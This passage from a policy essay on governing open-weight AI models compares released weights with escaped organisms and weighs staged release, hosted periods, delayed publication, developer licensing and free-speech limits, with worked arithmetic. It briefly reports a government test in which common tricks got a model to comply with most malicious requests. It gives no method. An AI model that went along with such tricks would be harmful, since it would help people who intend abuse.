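By then the county had listed the grass as a noxious weed, which made landowners responsible for removing it. High Country News reported that controlling it cost $250,000 a year. Scotts kept helping for a time, and in 2017 it helped win approval for another weedkiller that farmers could use near water all summer. An APHIS official said that if the grass spread further, the agency would encourage Scotts to do the right thing, but it could no longer compel the company.

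This suggests that later decisions still matter when nobody can recall the organism. The duties imposed on Scotts greatly reduced the number of plants after the escape, and landowners had much to lose when those duties ended. They ended because of the statute's definition of a pest and the department's agreement with the company, although the grass was still there. Jerry Erstrom, who chaired the county's weed board, had wanted Scotts to put $4 million in escrow for future control, enough for 16 years at the reported cost. A regulator could demand such a deposit before a field trial, while the company still needs its approval.

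### The weevil that ate the wrong thistles

*Rhinocyllus conicus* is a small European weevil whose larvae eat the developing seeds of thistles. Canada released it in 1968 and the United States in 1969 to control musk thistle, a European weed that spoils pasture. The weevil controlled the thistle well in many places, and people carried it from state to state.

Researchers had tested which plants the weevil would accept. They knew it could develop on *Cirsium* thistles, a genus that includes many native North American species, but it clearly preferred musk thistle. They had tested few of the native species, and hardly anyone at the time thought thistles were worth protecting.

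In 1997 Svata Louda and colleagues reported in *Science* that the weevil was spreading on native thistles in the central United States and greatly reducing their seed production. Native flies that feed in the same flower heads were scarcer where weevils were common. Platte thistle, a Nebraska prairie species, suffered particularly badly.

Amy Arnett and Louda repeated the original kind of test after the weevil's release and found that its preferences had hardly changed, which suggests that it had not evolved a new diet. The early tests correctly showed what the weevil could eat and which plant it liked best, but they could not predict how many weevils would reach prairies where musk thistle was rare, or what would happen to the native thistles there. Tests of AI models have a similar gap, since a score for helping with laboratory procedures is weak evidence of how many people will try to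 misuse the model.

The Department of Agriculture later stopped permitting people to move the weevil between states. This may have slowed the weevil's spread, but it did not remove established populations.

Host testing had begun to change before the damage became known. Researchers used to test mainly crops and other useful plants. In 1974 the Australian entomologist A. J. Wapshere proposed testing the target weed's closest relatives first, then more distant ones, because an insect is most likely to attack plants similar to its usual host. American test lists now also give much more attention to native and endangered plants, and an advisory group with members from several federal agencies reviews proposed releases.

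The record since then is encouraging. A 2014 review by Max Suckling and René Sforza of 512 insects and other agents released against weeds around the world found no known significant harm to other plants from more than 99 percent of them. Some harm may have gone unnoticed, because nobody counts most wild plants regularly. Suckling and Sforza thought that regulators would not permit the weevil today. Stricter testing can also reject a safe insect, which leaves ranchers with the weed.

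The argument for a single decision is close to correct for weed-eating insects. Government scientists usually release them as a public service, and once the insects have spread, often no seller profits from them and no customer needs to buy more. The regulator then has nobody to impose continuing duties on, so it has good reason to concentrate on the tests before release.

### What carries over to model weights

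EPA can't remove Bt genes from the countryside, but its refuge rules still work because they bind companies that want to keep selling seed and, through them, the farmers who want to keep buying it. EPA can also tighten the rules when pests adapt. So a regulator can keep useful powers over something it can't recall, as long as someone it can reach still needs something from it or from a company it regulates.

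Some users of open-weight models are in a position like the farmers'. A business that builds a product on a published model may want support or the next version, and a company that sells access to the model wants to stay in the market, so both have reason to accept continuing duties. The case of someone who downloads the file once and needs nothing more is closer to that of the weevil, because that person lacks these reasons to accept continuing duties.

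The timing of the duties also matters. EPA writes them into the registration at the start, and an EU applicant must submit its monitoring plan before it gets consent. But the department negotiated the long-term arrangements for the bentgrass 12 years after the escape, when Scotts no longer wanted to sell the grass and had little to gain from the agency except an end to its responsibilities.

### Where the comparison fails

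Organisms spread without anyone wanting them to, but only where they can live. Bentgrass needs moisture and can't survive in the dry country around the irrigated fields, so survey teams know to look along ditches and canals. They can identify the modified grass by crushing a few blades in a vial and using a test strip. A copy of a model is harder to find, because it can sit on an encrypted drive in any country.

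Regulators also have some time to act after an organism is released, because it takes time to spread over a distance. Wind and pollen carried bentgrass genes a few miles in a season, whereas several companies in different places offered Kimi K3 on the day Moonshot published it.

Released weights are easier to manage than released organisms in one respect, because a file does nothing until someone runs it and people tend to abandon old models when better ones appear. The weevil, by contrast, still eats native thistles even though nobody has any use for it there.

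The largest difference is that people can modify a model on purpose. Bentgrass has crossed with two related species in Oregon, but only by accident. Insects become resistant to Bt through random mutation and selection, which is why a refuge can slow the spread of resistance so predictably. People who attack a model's safeguards, however, can study them and work around them.

Breeding also gives a regulator a chance to intervene that retraining does not. In a registration letter, EPA (2022) allows the seed company Pioneer to cross a Bt maize with other registered Bt maize approved for such combinations. Pioneer will probably comply, because it needs years of field work to develop a new variety and a legal market to sell it in. A person who combines or retrains models doesn't need years of work or a legal market, and may finish the same day.

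## Adding continuing duties to the release decision

The Environmental Protection Agency still has some control over Bt maize because seed companies want to keep selling it. A regulator could seek similar control over the developers of open-weight models. It could require them to host a model for a while before publishing it, or let them publish only models that have fallen behind the best ones. It could also license the companies and refuse to approve the next release from any company that broke the rules.

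### Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3

In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps, and somebody decides before each step whether to go on. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 this way in August 2026. The company started from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and gave it more training on long programming tasks. It writes in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking ability developed faster than it had expected.

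Z.AI reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, compared with 83.8 percent for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 scored much lower than Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into working attacks, with 54.4 percent against 78.0 percent. Baptista and Chen, covering the launch for Reuters, noted that nobody had independently verified these results.

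On 14 August Z.AI announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks. In the meantime only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.AI published the weights on 28 August, after what it called two weeks of additional safety evaluation, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). By 6 September the model's Hugging Face page showed about 410,000 downloads and 37 compressed versions.

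Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying an open release. Wagner isn't a neutral observer, because Concordia wrote its framework for open-weight models with Z.AI. But the delay suggests that a commercial developer can release a model in stages without losing its audience.

Staging gives the developer some evidence from real use in time to act on it, and it also gives defenders a head start. According to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*, Z.AI said its models had already found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, and it offered to scan more open-source projects for free. If a project repairs a flaw before the model is published, attackers can't use the downloaded model to exploit that flaw there. But two weeks is a short head start, because many organisations take longer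 than that to install a repair once it's available.

### What a hosted period is worth

Hosting can be added to the earlier worked example, in which a model had a 4 percent chance (p) of being dangerous. Publishing it brought benefits of 10 in each of two periods and, if it was dangerous, did harm of 200 in each. Suppose now that only use reveals whether the model is dangerous. A regulator that withholds it from all use in the first period then knows no more when it decides again in the second.

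Suppose also that hosting the model for the first period brings half the benefit of publishing it, because some people need their own copy, and does just as much harm. If the model is safe, the developer publishes it in the second period and the total is 5 + 10 = 15. If it is dangerous, the regulator finds out and blocks publication, so the total is 5 − 200 = −195. On average, hosting first is worth:

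(1 − p)(15) + p(5 − 200) = 6.6

| Decision | If the model is safe | If it is dangerous | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 20 | −380 | 4 |
| Wait one period, learn nothing, then publish | 10 | −190 | 2 |
| Host for one period, then publish if safe | 15 | −195 | 6.6 |

Hosting first is the best choice here even though it gives up half of the first period's benefit and prevents none of that period's harm. A real host could probably prevent some of the harm by blocking dangerous requests and closing abusive accounts. If it prevented half of it, the value of hosting first would rise to 10.6.

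These figures assume that the regulator always detects a dangerous model while it is hosted. If the regulator misses the danger, it permits publication and the loss in the second period is 190. Hosting first then beats immediate publication only if the regulator detects a dangerous model at least 66 percent of the time. If the host also prevents half the harm, 13 percent is enough. A regulator that is unsure how much it will learn from hosting should therefore care a lot about how well the host controls misuse.

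If laboratory tests can find a danger, it makes sense to run them before opening even a hosted version to the public. In the original example, the regulator could learn the truth without anybody using the model, and waiting was worth 9.6.

### What a hosted period can miss

The main objection to staging is that hosted use reveals least about the dangers that publication adds, so the regulator would still need tests like those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers repeat the affected tests whenever the release mode changes, as it does when a hosted model is published.

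Protections on the hosted version also end when the weights are published. Z.AI planned to reserve GLM-5.3's most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, but it acknowledged that it could not control how people used the model once the weights were public. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls these protections temporary guardrails. It contrasts Z.AI with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models and do not plan to publish the weights.

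Z.AI kept one continuing power in the model's licence terms. A company with annual revenue above $10 billion has to pass a security review before it can offer GLM-5.3 to customers as a service. Small hosts and private users need no review, so the requirement covers only a handful of the largest cloud companies, which are also the hosts least likely to tolerate obvious abuse.

The value of a staged release also depends on how well the final decision is made. Z.AI chose the length of the delay, ran the evaluation and judged the result. It had announced the approximate publication date before the evaluation was complete, as Moonshot had with Kimi K3. When customers and investors expect the weights around a certain date, a company needs strong evidence to hold them back. If a regulator wanted the hosted period to be more than a formality, it would have to set the conditions for publication beforehand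 and be able to refuse permission.

Compulsory hosting would burden some developers more than others. Z.AI already runs a commercial service, but a university group that trains a capable model may have no way to serve it to thousands of people. The regulator might have to let such a group use someone else's service, or exempt models below some level of ability.

### Publishing models that are no longer the best

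A developer could also keep its newest model hosted and publish an older or weaker one. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, proposes a bargain along these lines. The leading American laboratories have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, a legal protection that would let them cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. Under the proposal, Congress would grant it to laboratories that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation.

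The institute's main aim is to compete with China. It reports that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of open-weight downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, and American models for 36.5 percent. It thinks American companies lose developers partly because their open releases are irregular, so nobody can plan around the next one. It also worries about the security of Chinese models. It cites an American government evaluation in which testers used common tricks to get past models' refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American reference models.

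Delay has considerable advantages as a safety measure. By the time an older model is published, customers may have used it or a stronger hosted model for months, so more of its dangers are known. Defenders have also had time to use the stronger model. If other developers have published similar models in the meantime, releasing this one may add little risk.

Tse and colleagues decide how much testing an open release needs by comparing it with the best closed models. A release that goes beyond those models would get the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One that matches them would get standardised tests, and one well below them would need only a simplified evaluation. This would spare most small developers the cost of a full review.

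How far a model lags behind the best one doesn't measure how dangerous it is. Suppose that in January a hosted model becomes able to guide a novice through making a pathogen. A rule that open models must stay six months behind would let developers release an open model with the same ability in July, whether or not anyone had a vaccine. Because the rule delays every dangerous ability by the same amount, the independent evaluation has to identify the ones that need a longer delay.

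The length of the delay is also hard to choose. The Manhattan Institute cites an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that the best open Chinese models trail the closed leaders by four to seven months on hacking tasks. If American developers had to wait twelve months, their open models would be five to eight months behind the Chinese ones, and few people would choose them for hacking or for defence. A three-month wait would let them compete but give defenders little extra time. The Manhattan Institute accepts that a model has to be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish and unlikely to expose its developer's secrets. It thinks such models exist, but only within a narrow range.

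The bargain might also put pressure on the evaluators to pass models, both from laboratories that had promised regular releases and from politicians who wanted American models to win. But the government could withdraw the safe harbour's legal protection from a laboratory that published a model without the evaluation, even though nobody could retrieve the model.

### Licensing the developer

The government would have more to withdraw if developers needed its permission to operate. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws on the most advanced AI should apply to the large companies that develop it rather than to particular models or uses. They don't propose a licence or take a position on how strict the rules should be, but their argument is relevant to deciding who would need a licence.

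They object to the usual practice of deciding which models a law covers by counting the calculations used in training. California's SB 1047 set its threshold at 10²⁶ calculations. In September 2024, shortly before the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by using more computing power on each question. A small version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, yet it would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold.

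Which computing counts toward the limit is also uncertain. Lawmakers have to decide whether to include the computing a developer uses to write training material with another model, and the computing used in training runs that fail and start again. Every answer gives developers a way to keep a model just under the limit, and regulators a reason to investigate how developers calculated the total.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest basing the threshold on a company's total annual spending on AI research or computing instead. They estimate that five to ten American companies work at the leading edge, and this threshold would be easier to apply to them. The rules could then cover everything such a company does, including how it guards its secrets and whether employees could sabotage its safety systems. A release permit would leave out most of this.

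A developer's spending is a poor guide to danger when weights are public. A small company can download a leading model, remove its safeguards and publish the result for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to develop. A law that covered only big spenders would not apply to that company, so a regulator that licensed large developers would still need some rule for people who alter and republish their models.

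### Supervisors and charters

Banking shows what continuous supervision of a company can involve. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Supervisors receive daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports from large banks, and can also demand documents, question staff and attend meetings. They mostly check whether the bank manages its own risks properly, and look into particular decisions when something seems wrong.

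A similar team at an AI developer could read internal test results as they came in, examine the model before anyone outside the company used it, and ask why the company had dismissed a warning. The team would already know the company well by the time a model was ready to publish. This would be much better than having an agency first see the model a few weeks before release. The supervisors could probably do much of the work remotely, as many bank supervisors do.

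Supervisors in close contact with a company may come to share the outlook of the people they watch, or hope to work for them later at a higher salary. They also have a lot of discretion, so outsiders can't easily tell a sensible judgement from a favour. Even a team of 20 would depend on the company to select and explain most of the information. Supervision on this scale is practical for only a few companies, while anyone with the weights can produce a new version of an open model.

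On 1 October 2026, Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of Congress, proposed a much broader system in a framework for a National AI Charter Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes the framework, which is not yet a bill. An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority. Charters would require reapproval every ten years.

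Under the framework, a company with this permission would still have to demonstrate the safety of its high-risk systems in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before releasing them. Officials and certified nonprofits could test systems that are in use. Executives would certify their company's safety and compliance every quarter, under penalty of perjury, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown.

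Most of these duties could apply to a developer of open-weight models, but the shutdown duty has the same problem with downloaded copies as the AI Kill Switch Act. The framework doesn't define "AI company", so it's unclear whether someone who retrains a published model would need a charter.

Moonshot published the successor to Kimi K3 after 101 days. A company that kept up that pace would publish about 36 models in the ten years between licence renewals, so renewal alone would give the government little control over any of them. Approval before each release would matter much more, because a company that wanted to publish again in four months would have to satisfy the regulator now.

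### When the threat of refusing the next release works

A regulator can refuse a company permission to release its next model, even though it can't recall the last one. This gives the regulator leverage over developers who expect to need permission again.

Suppose that a developer would gain G by breaking a rule, and that future permission is worth V to it. If the regulator catches the breach, with probability q, it refuses all future releases. A developer that complies keeps V. A developer that breaks the rule gets G and has a 1 − q chance of keeping V, which is worth G + (1 − q)V on average. It therefore does better to comply if:

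qV > G

If the gain is $50 million and the chance of detection is 30 percent, future permission has to be worth more than about $167 million. It might easily be worth that much to a large company with a series of models planned, but perhaps not to a small one.

Some breaches are much easier to detect than others. Everyone can see when a company publishes weights without approval, so q is close to 1 and V has to exceed only about $50 million. A company that hides a bad test result may never be caught. Supervision by a resident team would help here. If it raised the chance of detection from 30 to 60 percent, the required V would fall to about $83 million. If the chance stayed at 30 percent, adding a $100 million fine would reduce the required V to about $67 million.

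The developer also has to believe the threat. If it expects the regulator to back down half the time, V has to be twice as large, about $333 million. The NRC's hesitation over Davis-Besse suggests a company might reasonably doubt the threat, especially if its models have become important to the economy or the armed forces.

The threat barely deters a developer that plans only one release, because V is close to zero for that developer. The regulator could ask for a deposit before publication, like the fund that an Oregon official wanted from the company behind the escaped bentgrass. In the example, the deposit would have to exceed $167 million if no future permission were at stake. A deposit that large would stop a university from publishing anything, so a regulator would need to require large deposits only for models with a serious chance of doing great harm.

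A foreign developer may need nothing from an American regulator either. The United States could bar it from selling to American customers, but a company that gives its weights away may earn little from those customers. China's government has much more power over Z.AI and Moonshot, since both have their staff and offices there. Licensing developers would therefore work far better if the main countries with leading developers acted together.

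After releasing a model, a developer can report misuse, fund repairs, keep testing the model and help investigators trace altered copies, but it can't control what other people do with a file they already have. If the regulator made permission for its next release depend on their behaviour, the developer would have a strong reason never to publish a model, and little power to improve the outcome if it did.

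The inequality leaves out the harm to everyone else. If a company concealed a dangerous test result and somebody used the published model to start an epidemic, refusing the company's next model would not remedy the harm. The threat of refusal can make a developer more honest before a release and more helpful afterwards, but when the possible harm is that large, the regulator still has to get the first decision right.

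### The American review and the open-weight exemption

American policy moved in nearly the opposite direction in 2026, when Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, created a voluntary review of the most capable models before release. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) makes the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding which models are covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability. A participating developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners, and the developer and the government then choose some of those partners together.

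The order doesn't mention open weights. Its tests cover only hacking, so a model could pose a serious biological danger without qualifying for review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other possible gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

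On 4 August officials met the leading American companies at the White House and told them that the review would not apply to open-weight models. Both accounts of this decision rely on unnamed sources. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report, emphasises Chinese models, while *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes an exemption for open models in general. If the reports are right, the government chose to review only the models that a developer could still withdraw.

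The administration had some reasons for a light approach. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said it wanted to support American open-source AI and warned that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. Dahlkamp and colleagues add that open models did not yet match the most advanced American ones. Another argument for the exemption is that Chinese developers had little reason to volunteer for an American security review, so including open models might have delayed American releases while leaving the strongest open models untested.

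Cairncross's warning is a fair criticism of detailed rules, and Ball and Ramakrishnan would probably agree with some of it. But it applies equally to closed models, which the administration did include. The argument that open models are less capable is better, but it soon became less convincing. Ten days after the meeting, Z.AI announced a model that it said was slightly better than Mythos 5 at finding software flaws. Even if that claim was exaggerated, a fixed exemption for open models assumes that they will remain less capable than closed ones.

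Dario Amodei wanted mandatory reviews of both open and closed models, so the exemption was a setback for him. MacCarthy also argues that the government's review should include open weights. The point about Chinese developers isn't a full answer to them, because the government could enforce a mandatory review, unlike a voluntary one, by making it a condition of selling a model, or access to it, in the United States.

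The government can still test open models after publication, as its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did with GLM-5.2. But those tests come too late to delay or stop the release, which is the purpose of a review beforehand.

Other critics think the review is already too strong. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review is voluntary in name only. Two weeks after the June letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, saying the government had requested this. OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose two products and might well have felt unable to refuse. In July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

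The think tank often criticizes the administration, but it wants Congress to create a clear process for officials to temporarily restrict models, including open-weight ones. Officials would have to disclose what they had done and defend it in court. This would remedy both problems with the current arrangement, which coerces some closed developers and doesn't cover open ones.

The exemption may not be permanent. In mid-August Axios reported that the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models as their abilities caught up. Conner (2026), who also wrote the think tank's article, reports in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that the framework was still secret on 13 October and that which models it covered was still an open question. Officials could therefore have narrowed or dropped the exemption without the public knowing.

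### Monitoring instead of restricting

An earlier American policy made a more considered case for not restricting open models. In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) to study models with widely available weights. In July 2024 the agency concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence about the risks, compare it with thresholds for action and be ready to restrict later models if necessary.

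This policy is attractive because it avoids wrongly refusing releases while officials learn. A government that monitors can still withhold later models, but not those already published. Delaying publication, as in the worked example, leaves a regulator able to withhold the model under review. The NTIA's approach is therefore reasonable if dangerous abilities emerge gradually and officials can use each model to anticipate the next. It would fail if one release brought a sudden jump in those abilities.

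GLM-5.3 is a mild example of such a jump. It used the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, but its ExploitBench score rose from 24.4 to 54.4 percent, which surprised even Z.AI. A monitor who had studied GLM-5.2 carefully would have known that the next version would probably be better at hacking, but might not have expected its score to more than double.

Monitoring also needs people with the authority to act on what they find. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. CAISI still tests important models, but a policy of monitoring first and restricting later depends on thresholds agreed in advance and a law that lets an agency enforce them. Without those, people have to argue about what to do after each worrying result, and the developer can publish the model in the meantime.

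### Licences to publish and free speech

Any American system that required approval before publication would face a First Amendment challenge as a prior restraint on speech. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a ban.

It is uncertain whether weights count as speech. A developer can argue that it publishes them to share knowledge and that researchers learn from them. In 1999 a federal appeals court treated the source code of an encryption program as speech and held that the government could not require a licence to publish it online, though the court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. But programmers can read source code, whereas nobody can take in an idea by reading billions of weights, and most people download weights to make a machine do something.

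Even if weights are speech, a court might allow the government to regulate what they do. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court accepted that computer code can be speech but found that the order targeted the program's function. The government could make a similar argument about a model that helped people break into computers. But copies of the DVD program stayed easy to find, which suggests that such an order would be hard to enforce.

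A licensing system for AI models would be easier to defend if it had clear standards, a short deadline and a regulator that had to justify each refusal to a judge. The Supreme Court required similar protections in a 1965 film censorship case, where it held that the censor must decide quickly, go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof. No federal agency now has clear authority to run such a system, so Congress would have to create it.

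Hosting a model before publishing it fits these requirements fairly well, because the delay is limited and people can use the model in the meantime. An indefinite ban on public download of the strongest models would be harder to justify, because someone would have to show that each model was still dangerous, and the evidence might be secret.

A regulator that threatens to refuse a company's next release may be legally unable to carry out the threat if model weights are speech. In 1931 the US Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota law that let judges close a newspaper because of what it had already printed. A regulator would be doing something similar if it blocked a harmless model because the developer had concealed a test result about an earlier one. Fining the developer for the concealment would carry much less legal risk, but deterrence would then depend mostly on the size of the fine.
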